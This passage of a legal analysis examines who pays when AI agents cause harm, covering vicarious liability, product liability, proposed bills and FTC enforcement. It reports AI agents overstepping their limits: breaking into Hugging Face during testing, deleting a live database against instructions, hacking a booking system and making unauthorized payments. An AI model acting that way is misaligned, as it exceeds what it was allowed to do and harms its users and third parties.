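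The result would probably be different if a human technician had deleted the same records. Deleting a customer's live records without opening them is careless. Because the technician was doing the job the host gave him, the host would be vicariously liable for the whole $200,000, even if it had trained and supervised him well.

A court that treated the AI agent like an employee could reach the same result. It would ask whether the deletion would have been careless if a person had done it and whether it fell within the work the host had assigned, and the answer to both questions is yes.

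Vicarious liability still requires a wrongful act. If the chain had labeled the folder "old copies, safe to delete", a careful technician might have deleted it too, and the host would owe nothing.

The obstacle is the judge-made rule that an AI agent is only an instrument. Judges can change that rule, but they may prefer to leave such a large change to legislatures. University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. They would probably be just as reluctant to impose it on a careful host.

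### Should the deployer pay as an employer would?

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that companies should answer for their AI agents as they do for their staff. In a passage quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, he asks why a company would otherwise hire human writers, lawyers or doctors, when AI is cheaper and would also give the employer an excuse for its mistakes. If the host were not liable for its AI agent, replacing its technicians with one would save it their salaries and also let it stop paying for a class of accidents that it used to pay for. Its customers would bear those losses without having had any say in the change.

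Lior has also proposed treating AI systems like employees for this purpose. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose an approach to attribution that could apply to deployers too. The law firm Jones Walker explains that, under this approach, the developer, the deployer, the company that integrates the AI agent into other systems, and the user could all be responsible.

The strongest objection is that no one has settled what it means for software to be careless. Ramakrishnan accepts that an AI agent can have intentions in the relevant sense, so he sees little conceptual difficulty in saying that one committed something like an intentional tort. He thinks negligence is much harder, because a model may produce an answer without any deliberation that a court could assess. Some scholars suggest comparing the model's error rate with that of competent people. Suppose human technicians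 wrongly delete a customer's records once in 10,000 jobs, and an AI agent does so once in 100,000. By that measure the agent was not negligent, because it makes this mistake a tenth as often as people do. But a court that looked only at one of the agent's wrongful deletions would find a mistake that any careful technician would have avoided.

Vicarious liability for people avoids this problem by judging the particular act, so an employer is still liable for one careless act by an excellent employee. Courts could do the same for AI agents, but only where a human standard exists. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI assistant that runs an entire smart home and burns it down, where no human job is similar enough for a fair comparison. He also points out that comparisons with professionals become circular once most professionals use the same model.

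The approach would also miss some careless deployers. Suppose the host had carelessly given its AI agent an outdated customer list, and the agent reasonably relied on the list when it deleted the records. The agent would have acted as a careful technician would, so there would be no wrong to attribute to the host. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about a developer that supplies its model with an unreliable database. Victims would therefore still need ordinary negligence claims.

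Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether it is fair for users, including small businesses with little technical expertise, to bear all these risks. A hosting company can reasonably be expected to understand deletion permissions, but a florist who buys an AI agent to answer email may have no idea how it could fail. Employers of any size face vicarious liability for their employees, but a florist knows far more about supervising a shop assistant than about supervising a language model. The florist might have a claim against the developer, though that claim has its own difficulties.

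The employer comparison seems most convincing when an AI agent takes over a job that people used to do, as with the deleted records. A court can then apply the standard it would use for a person doing that job, and the deployer has usually saved money by switching.

### Judging the company instead of the software

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes objective standards because AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. These standards measure conduct against what the law expects, regardless of what anyone was thinking. The paper argues that the people and companies that design, deploy and use the AI are responsible.

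A court would therefore examine the host's decisions to use an AI agent for maintenance, give it deletion rights, and let it work at night without supervision. Juries already judge similar decisions about other machines. The court would not need to determine what the agent intended or whether it had been careless.

But if the objective standard is reasonable care, the chain's position hasn't changed. The host took reasonable care, so the chain pays for the host's accident. Ayres and Balkin's approach handles missing intent much better than it handles a careful company whose AI agent still does damage. Courts could choose a stricter objective standard, such as liability without fault, but they would need a reason to treat AI agents more harshly than other useful machines that sometimes fail.

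### Following the AI agent's steps

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests that courts use the audit log to find the step that caused the harm, and then ask who controlled and authorized it. Applied to the deleted records, the test has four parts:

1. Did a person set the overall goal? Yes, the host wanted more storage space.
2. Do the AI agent's logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Yes, deleting files frees up space.
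3. Was the act within the AI agent's permissions? Yes, because the host had made them broad.
4. Was the act risky, for example because it was irreversible or affected a third party, and did the AI agent go ahead without confirmation? Yes.

The AI agent was pursuing the host's goal by a means nobody at the host had approved. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, who receives a goal and chooses how to reach it. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for their contractors' methods. But Yao would still hold liable the developer or deployer that gave the agent dangerous powers without adequate limits. The host chose the agent's permissions, so it could well have to pay.

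The approach is useful when the user and the deployer are different people. Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and eventually spent almost 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a request for meetings should not authorize a five-figure commitment, and that the companies behind the agent may be liable if they set no spending cap and required no confirmation.

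Yao applies a different rule when an AI agent abandons its task entirely. Suppose the maintenance AI agent had stopped clearing storage and started using the chain's account to send strangers investment offers. Yao compares this to an employee's frolic, for which the employer is not liable. Under Yao's approach, the person who assigned the task would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective product.

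This is the weakest part of the theory, because the deployer's position improves as the AI agent behaves worse. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the victim can sue the employee. When an AI agent does, the victim could sue only the developer, and courts may not accept that the developer's software is a product. DeMott's view that a malfunctioning program is a broken tool avoids this result. In California, a deployer that called its AI agent's conduct a frolic would come very close to saying that the AI agent had caused the harm autonomously, which AB 316 forbids. The Assembly committee foresaw that the owners of "rogue AI" might try this argument.

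Yao's method also depends on records that the defendant usually controls. If the host kept poor logs, the chain could not show which steps led to the deletion. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whichever company controlled the missing records, which would give deployers a reason to keep complete records.

### When a type of failure is well known

By late 2026, deployers could hardly claim that they had never heard of AI agents doing damage. In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it not to change anything, although he later recovered the data. Axios reported that an Australian had asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. After the Hugging Face attack, Stan (2026) told general readers in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*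 that AI agents were breaking into companies on their own.

Yet the host could not have predicted that its AI agent would mistake one chain's orders for duplicates and delete them on a particular night. Whether the deletion was foreseeable therefore depends on how the court describes it. Every accident is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "AI agents make mistakes", but no accident is foreseeable if the description includes the folder, the date and the agent's exact reasoning.

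Courts usually take a middle position and ask whether the harm was of the general type that made the conduct risky. The exact way it happened matters much less. The Restatement (Third) of Torts gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. The hunter is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if she drops the gun on her toe, because that risk is not what made giving her the gun careless. Giving an AI agent deletion rights is risky because it may delete the wrong thing, so the loss of the chain's records was foreseeable in the legal sense. If the agent had instead emailed insults to the chain's customers, the host would have a better argument against liability.

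Lior makes a similar argument about AI systems in general, saying that their failures to follow human aims are foreseeable as a class even when no one can predict a particular failure. Yao accepts that this foreseeability can establish a duty of care but says it does not show how to divide fault among several companies. Foreseeability also does not prove that any of them was careless. The host can admit it knew that AI agents sometimes delete live data and still win by showing that it took reasonable precautions.

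Knowledge about a particular AI agent should count for more than general news about AI agents. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who committed the fraud. The court emphasized that the bank knew or should have known from this employee's past behavior that he was a risk. Knowing that bankers sometimes steal would not have been enough. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue for a wider duty on developers, but it fits deployers too. If the host's AI agent had deleted the wrong folder during testing, the host would have had the same kind of warning as the bank.

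An accident at another company is harder to classify. One banker's fraud reveals little about the next banker, but two companies may run copies of the same model, which share many tendencies. A report that this model had deleted a competitor's live data is therefore closer to a warning about the host's own AI agent. It would also change what counts as reasonable care, because a higher probability of loss justifies more expensive precautions. In the earlier example, the host did not have to spend $60,000 a year on human approval to prevent an expected loss of $4,000. If the reports showed that the chance of a wrongful deletion was 1 in 3, the expected loss would be about $67,000, and the host would have to pay for the approvals or remove the agent's deletion rights.

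## When can the developer of the model be made to pay?

If the hosting company was careful, the furniture chain that lost its records may recover nothing from it. The chain could then sue the software vendor that built the maintenance AI agent and sold it to the host, or the other company that trained the agent's underlying model. The chain never dealt with either company, but that alone does not bar a suit. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft came loose and the car hit an oncoming car. California's highest court let the people in the oncoming car sue the first car's manufacturer.

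In theory, product liability lets a claimant win without proving that anyone was careless. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, treats negligence as the default and product liability as the stricter regime. He thinks today's AI agents resemble traditional products more than most people assume.

### Is software a product?

The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Software that a customer uses over the internet is not tangible, so a product liability claim over it would have to rely on that similarity.

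The Ninth Circuit considered a related problem in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be more like a chart.

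In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in the conversations.

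The ruling has limited force. Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. Her decision does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Her distinction should still help people harmed by AI agents. A complaint about a deleted folder concerns the software's action rather than an idea it expressed, and a missing confirmation step is a design choice much like a missing age check. But Character.AI was a finished app that a company offered to the public, while the maintenance agent is a business tool that the host configured for itself. Courts are more inclined to treat customized software as a service than as a product.

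Updates cause another difficulty. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful as the system changes after release. Courts normally judge a product as it was when it left the seller. A developer that hosts its own model may replace it several times a year, so the chain would first have to show which version deleted the records. On the other hand, a developer that can change its product at any time can't easily claim that it had no control over the problem.

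### Defects and safer designs

The law recognizes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. This category rarely fits software because every copy is the same.

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. In practice, this test is close to how courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk in negligence cases. The chain could propose a 24-hour delay before deletions become final as the alternative design. That argument may work better against the vendor than against the host, because the vendor could have built the delay once for all its customers.

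A safer design for the model itself is harder to propose. The chain would need an expert to show that different training would have prevented the mistake without making the model much worse at other work.

The law is more favorable to plaintiffs in California, where many AI developers are based. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof matters for AI because the developer has nearly all the relevant information.

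A warning claim depends on what the developer knew and what it told its customers. The chain has a weak claim if the documentation said that the agent sometimes deletes live files, but a much stronger one if the developer saw this in testing and left it out. Under the Restatement, though, a warning generally doesn't excuse a seller that could reasonably have adopted a safer design.

### Why a stranger's claim may fail

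Many losses from AI agents are purely financial, and product liability mostly covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. If an AI agent sends a supplier's payment to the wrong company, no one is injured and no property is damaged. Against a negligence claim, the developer could invoke the same limit on purely economic losses as the host. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court used that limit to bar claims by local businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The furniture chain would again have to argue that its records were property.

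The developer may also blame changes made by the deployer. It could say that it shipped the AI agent with cautious settings and that the host switched on automatic deletion. But a company that offers a setting can expect customers to use it, and a foreseeable change usually does not end the developer's responsibility. The developer's argument is stronger if the deployer retrained the model. Meta made a broader version of this argument against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, saying that many actors help to build AI systems. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepts the point when a user has massively changed a model, for example by retraining it.

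The company that trained the model has an additional defense, because it supplied only a component. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable only if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in fitting it into the final product and the combination caused the defect. For example, a company that sells sound sand is not liable just because a buyer uses it to make defective concrete.

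A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model will compare itself to the sand company. It is more exposed to liability if its engineers helped the vendor adapt the model for deleting files. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google on this theory because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. The chain could also argue that the model was the defective part, because the mistake was classifying live records as duplicates.

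Proving a defect is difficult. No expert can inspect a model and identify the faulty part, and the same instruction may produce a different result the next time. Courts sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, much as they infer carelessness, if other causes do not fully explain the accident. That inference works well for a new car whose brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, but less well for a model that mishandles one folder in thousands.

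Finally, the chain has to prove what caused a loss that involved three companies. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, writes that scholars of AI liability have largely avoided causation because it is extremely difficult to decide whether AI caused an accident. Here, the model misclassified the records, the vendor left out the delay and the host gave the agent broad permissions. The law allows an accident to have several causes, so the chain doesn't have to choose one. It must show, for each defendant, that the loss would not have happened without that company's mistake or defect.

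A state's rule for dividing damages can matter as much as proof. Suppose a jury assigns 20 percent of the $200,000 loss to the model's developer, 50 percent to the vendor and 30 percent to the host, and the vendor is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the chain collects $100,000. If the state applies joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect the whole sum from any responsible defendant, the chain can recover all $200,000 from the developer.

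### Accidents during the developer's own testing

A developer loses several of these defenses when its AI agents cause harm during its own tests, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. No deployer could have changed the settings, and no vendor had built something else around the model. OpenAI ran the test on its own systems, so Hugging Face can trace the break-in to a single company, which also holds the records.

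But product liability also becomes much harder to use, because it applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI had not supplied the agents in the test to anyone. Ramakrishnan identifies a developer's internal use of a model as one of the limits of product liability. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely mainly on negligence, where it could use the alerts OpenAI received before the attack. OpenAI could still raise arguments about financial loss, but Hugging Face could reply that the agents ran their own code on its servers.

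Hugging Face may never need to make those arguments. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that a company that does not sue may have recovered its losses through a private deal. Such a deal compensates the victim but produces no ruling that later victims can cite.

### The lawsuits so far

The main suits over what AI software did, as opposed to what it said, use other theories:

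| Lawsuit | What the software did | Main legal theories | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Shopped in customers' accounts | Hacking laws, then breach of contract | Back in the trial court after the Ninth Circuit reversed the injunction |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | California's hacking law | Filed in September 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Filed in November 2026 |
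| *Mobley v. Workday* | Screened out job applicants | Employment discrimination | A judge let the main claims proceed in 2024 |

The suit against Workday, which makes HR software, is the most useful case for people who want to sue a developer. PYMNTS mentions it in its account of Frankfurt Kurnit's analysis. The court accepted that Workday itself, not its program, could be liable as the legal agent of the employers that used its software. But this theory depends on the wording of discrimination statutes and would not help the furniture chain.

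None of these cases will settle whether an AI agent is a product, and Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in any of them.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some lawyers would avoid the arguments about products and defects altogether. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI much as they treat abnormally dangerous activities, for which the law imposes strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?*, his paper, begins with a person hit by rubble from a neighbor's blasting and another whose hand is bitten off by a neighbor's pet tiger. Both can recover damages even if the neighbor was careful.

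Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

Strict liability affects whether a company carries out an activity at all, as well as how carefully it does so. Suppose a test is worth $30 million to a developer but is expected to cause $50 million in damage to strangers, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, a developer that takes those precautions pays nothing, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the $50 million, so it would cancel the test or find a safer one.

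Courts have been reluctant to add to the list of dangerous activities. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railroad tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable, reasoning that ordinary care could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could similarly argue that ordinary care, in the form of a better sandbox, could have prevented the harm. A plaintiff would answer that nobody yet knows how to contain such systems reliably, and that strict liability is meant for risks that ordinary care can't reliably prevent.

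The condition about common use is also debatable, because many people use AI agents but very few companies train the models behind them. Weil concedes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial legal innovation. Because the rule concerns physical harm, it would do little for a company that had lost only data or money.

### Does current law already do enough?

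Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes that would hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He worries that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

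He worries that liability won't sufficiently deter catastrophes, because a developer can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million. But the developer expects to pay only $1 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil agrees that existing tort law does not sufficiently deter very large harms. He argues that liability can still work for AI, because the harm is likely to be traceable to particular systems and companies.

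In his earlier article about blasting and tigers, Weil discusses near misses, smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. A court could add punitive damages in those cases to make up for the payments that a company bankrupted by an actual disaster would never make. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) combines wider punitive damages with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses.

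In the example above, the developer's expected payments fall $99 million short of the expected damage. If a near miss has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, closing that gap with punitive damages would take an award of $9.9 billion for each near miss. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will satisfy the Constitution. That suggests a limit of around $9 million for a near miss that did $1 million of damage, so this part of the plan would need the Court to allow much larger awards.

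The Trump administration also favors liability, but it does not want new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that AI's "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws work better than new rules. They could cite *Garcia*, where a judge applied old product law to a new technology without a new law from Congress.

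Yet Bessent's sentence describes a stricter rule than the one courts apply. Developers are liable only if a victim proves carelessness or a defect and overcomes the other obstacles, and a company that lost only money often cannot do so. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's approach to lead to conflicts over who pays. If Bessent wants creators to be liable in general, he needs something closer to Weil's reforms than to current law.

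Other critics think liability law is already too threatening. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas School of Law fellow who wrote the AI Frontiers article mentioned above, argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to handle AI liability consistently and fairly. According to *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025), he also fears that different rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

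In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market and threatened the supply. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault and by limiting suits against manufacturers. An AI developer faces a similar problem if its model is useful to millions of people who pay very little for it, but the developer must pay for every serious mistake. The Argument gives the example of people who use AI to check quickly and cheaply whether they are seriously ill.

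*The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares a no-fault fund for harm from AI agents with ordinary liability and with immunity for developers that adopt safeguards, and suggests combining the approaches. A fund would pay victims such as the furniture chain without years of argument about the model. But if every developer paid the same contribution, a careless one would save money at the others' expense.

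### What the bills would change

Members of Congress and advocacy groups have proposed rules that range from partial immunity to strict liability:

| Proposal | What would make the developer liable | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product | The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes |
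| CLAIM Act draft | Harm caused by its AI agent, even if it took reasonable care | People harmed by the agent |
| RISE Act | Recklessness or willful misconduct, if a professional was using the product and the developer met the bill's conditions | No new right to sue |
| Future of Life Institute bill on catastrophes | Catastrophic harm caused by its model, without proof of fault or defect | Victims, including classes, and the attorney general |
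| Future of Life Institute bill on products | A defect under state product liability law | People who can already sue under state law |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the argument in *Garcia*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a plaintiff could win without pointing to a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. A court could also infer a defect from the type of accident. The developer would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous or defective products, even if it had used "all possible care".

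The deployer would normally leave the case unless it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would take its place and could try to recover the money later, according to the summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. This would protect the furniture chain at the host's expense if the developer went bankrupt.

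Two of the bill's provisions could matter for accidents like the one at Hugging Face. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, so the bill might cover internal tests that ordinary product liability does not cover. It would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened before then.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who focuses on AI agents, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Reasonable care would be no defense, so the furniture chain could skip most of the argument about what the developer should have done. It would still have to show which company's AI agent caused the loss.

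The RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would move the law in the opposite direction. The text before Congress would protect developers from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and update documentation, including the product's known limitations and failure modes. If an accountant's AI agent filed a tax return with serious errors, the client could sue the accountant but usually not the developer. This makes some sense when the accountant reviews the return, but less when the agent files it without review.

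The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published two model bills in July 2026 for lawmakers to adopt. Both cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both reject the defense that the AI acted on its own, as California's AB 316 already does. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The threshold can be met in one event or over 12 months. One chain's $200,000 loss would not qualify, but 5,000 similar losses within a year would meet the $1 billion threshold if the records counted as property.

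The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes a rule that would help with smaller accidents. The developer would be treated as the manufacturer unless somebody else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, so the developer would still be responsible if a host had only changed the permissions. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would look at human control mechanisms, security and testing before release.

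The proposals also differ in how much state law they would leave in place. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. The Institute's bills would add to existing claims. The RISE Act would bar state claims that fall within its immunity. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another Senate proposal, which would expressly cover financial harm. That coverage could help more victims of AI agents than any change to the standard of fault.

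Congress has passed none of these bills. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk lists cosponsors who joined in 2026. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse on January 3, 2027. Durbin leaves the Senate that day, so Hawley or another supporter would have to introduce it again.

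## What have the Federal Trade Commission and the White House said, and what is binding?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against the company behind an AI agent without waiting for Congress to pass any of those bills. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act has banned unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938, and the ban covers what a company does through software as well as through salespeople. The White House has issued an executive order, obtained promises from AI companies and demanded that they report incidents. Section 5 is binding, but the White House measures give companies almost no duties that a court would enforce.

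Only the Commission can enforce Section 5, so the furniture chain could not use it to sue over its deleted records. Banks and most nonprofits are outside the Commission's authority.

### What the company promised

Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a company deceives consumers if its claims, omissions or conduct are likely to mislead people acting reasonably on a material point, meaning one that probably affects their choices. The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, which makes Section 5 much easier to use against AI companies than the CFAA.

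Suppose a company advertises a shopping agent that "never spends more than you allow". A user sets a limit of $300, and the agent books a $1,400 hotel room. A reasonable customer would believe the advertisement, and few people would hand over a card without that kind of assurance. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the case would depend on the company's test results. If the tests showed overspending in 1 of every 50 purchases, the word "never" was deceptive from the day the advertisement ran, even if the agent almost always respected the limit and nobody had lost money yet.

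A company does not have a complete defense just because its advertising never mentions limits on its AI agent. A box labeled "spending limit" on the settings page implies that the agent will not spend more than the number entered. A line in the terms of service saying that the agent may exceed the limit would probably not help, because the Commission judges the overall impression, and fine print rarely corrects a misleading one.

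### Harm that people could not avoid

A practice can also be unfair even if nobody has made a false claim. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), the Commission must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In the hotel example, the practice would be selling a shopping agent with no hard cap on its spending. One overcharged traveler is probably not enough, but the Commission counts small losses to many people as substantial. An average overspend of $50 across 10,000 users adds up to $500,000. A user who set a limit had no practical way to avoid the loss, but one who switched off every approval prompt after a clear warning arguably could have avoided it. Few people benefit from an agent that can exceed their limit, and software that blocks the card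 at $300 is cheap. The Commission would have a weaker case if users had only asked for "a good hotel", because the company would have had no limit to enforce.

The injured person doesn't have to be a customer. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create and send checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit held the company responsible for an unfair practice, although it had not chosen the victims and they had never dealt with it. A developer whose AI agent drained a stranger's account could face the same argument. Hugging Face fits this test less well as a victim because the statute protects consumers, though the Commission has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers.

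### What a first violation costs

For a first violation, the Commission can order the company to stop, and its orders commonly last 20 years. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, leading staff to treat innocent shoppers as suspected thieves. The settlement barred Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for surveillance. A similar order could bar a company from letting its AI agent make purchases until the company had fixed the agent.

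An FTC order has to be specific, however. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security program, because the order did not say clearly enough what the laboratory had to do. An order to "keep AI agents under control" would have the same flaw, which the FTC could avoid by ordering a company to cap spending and keep logs for five years.

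The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and getting refunds for customers is also difficult. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the Commission had long used to obtain money from courts allows only injunctions. The Commission can still seek refunds, but the process is slower. It must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is much harder to show for a software failure than for a scam.

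Once a company is under an order, it faces penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of a 2012 privacy order. Some narrower laws allow fines for a first violation. For example, a company that hid the terms of an online subscription to its AI agent could be fined under such a law, but the fine would be for hiding the terms, not for anything the agent did.

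### Ferguson's position, from Rytr to AI agents

Andrew Ferguson, the Commission's chairman, first set out his view of AI tools in a 2024 dissent from its settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson, then a commissioner, argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid. He thought punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool because customers might misuse it stretched the Commission's authority and could discourage innovation. By the end of 2025, under Ferguson, the Commission had withdrawn the Rytr order on the grounds that it did not satisfy Section 5 and burdened AI innovation.

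He was willing to pursue AI companies over false advertising. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that he voted to act against DoNotPay, which promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one. While he was chairman, the Commission also ordered Workado to stop exaggerating the accuracy of its software for detecting AI-written text.

Ferguson discussed AI agents at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He said it was not the time for new laws, and he criticized companies for describing their software as if it were human to avoid blame. He said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story". PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) describes his message as a warning to businesses that use AI agents.

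Most of this is consistent. A fake review from Rytr's tool could hurt consumers only if a customer requested and posted it, so another person's wrongdoing came between the developer and the harm. When a company's own AI agent overspends or breaks into a server, there may be no outside wrongdoer. The Rytr case also concerned possible harm, whereas some AI agents have already caused damage.

But Ferguson's comparison with a tool covers only a tool that does what someone told it to do, and nobody told OpenAI's test agents to attack Hugging Face. It is also unclear who the "someone" is when a consumer gives a task to an AI agent that a large company built and runs. Taken literally, the comparison would put the blame on the consumer.

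Companies can also cite the Rytr dissent against the Commission. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that most reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data. If so, the Commission may struggle to show the consumer injury that Ferguson said it must prove. A deception case would avoid this problem because it does not require injury.

The Commission's draft policy statement from July 2026 is harder to reconcile with Ferguson's earlier caution in the Rytr case, where he objected to acting without proof of harm. In the draft, the Commission said that AI developers probably deceive the public if they steer a model's answers toward goals that users do not expect and fail to disclose it. Techdirt objected in an opinion piece that the draft does not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. Ferguson could correctly answer that deception and unfairness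 have different tests, but the draft still relies on a broad assumption about what consumers expect from a chatbot. The theory would be more persuasive against a shopping agent that secretly favored products whose makers paid its developer, because shoppers could lose money.

A chairman cannot create a rule in a speech, so Zweifel-Keegan overstates the law in saying that the remark about audit trails creates a de facto federal standard. Under that standard, companies would need logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the AI agent had and which limits the company enforced. Keeping these logs is still sound practice, because a company that advertises a spending limit will have trouble showing that the claim was true if it has no record of whether its AI agent stayed within the limit.

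### The investigation

On September 30, 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. An FTC official also confirmed the investigation to Capelouto and Gold (2026), who report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it began before the Hugging Face attack and so was not prompted by it.

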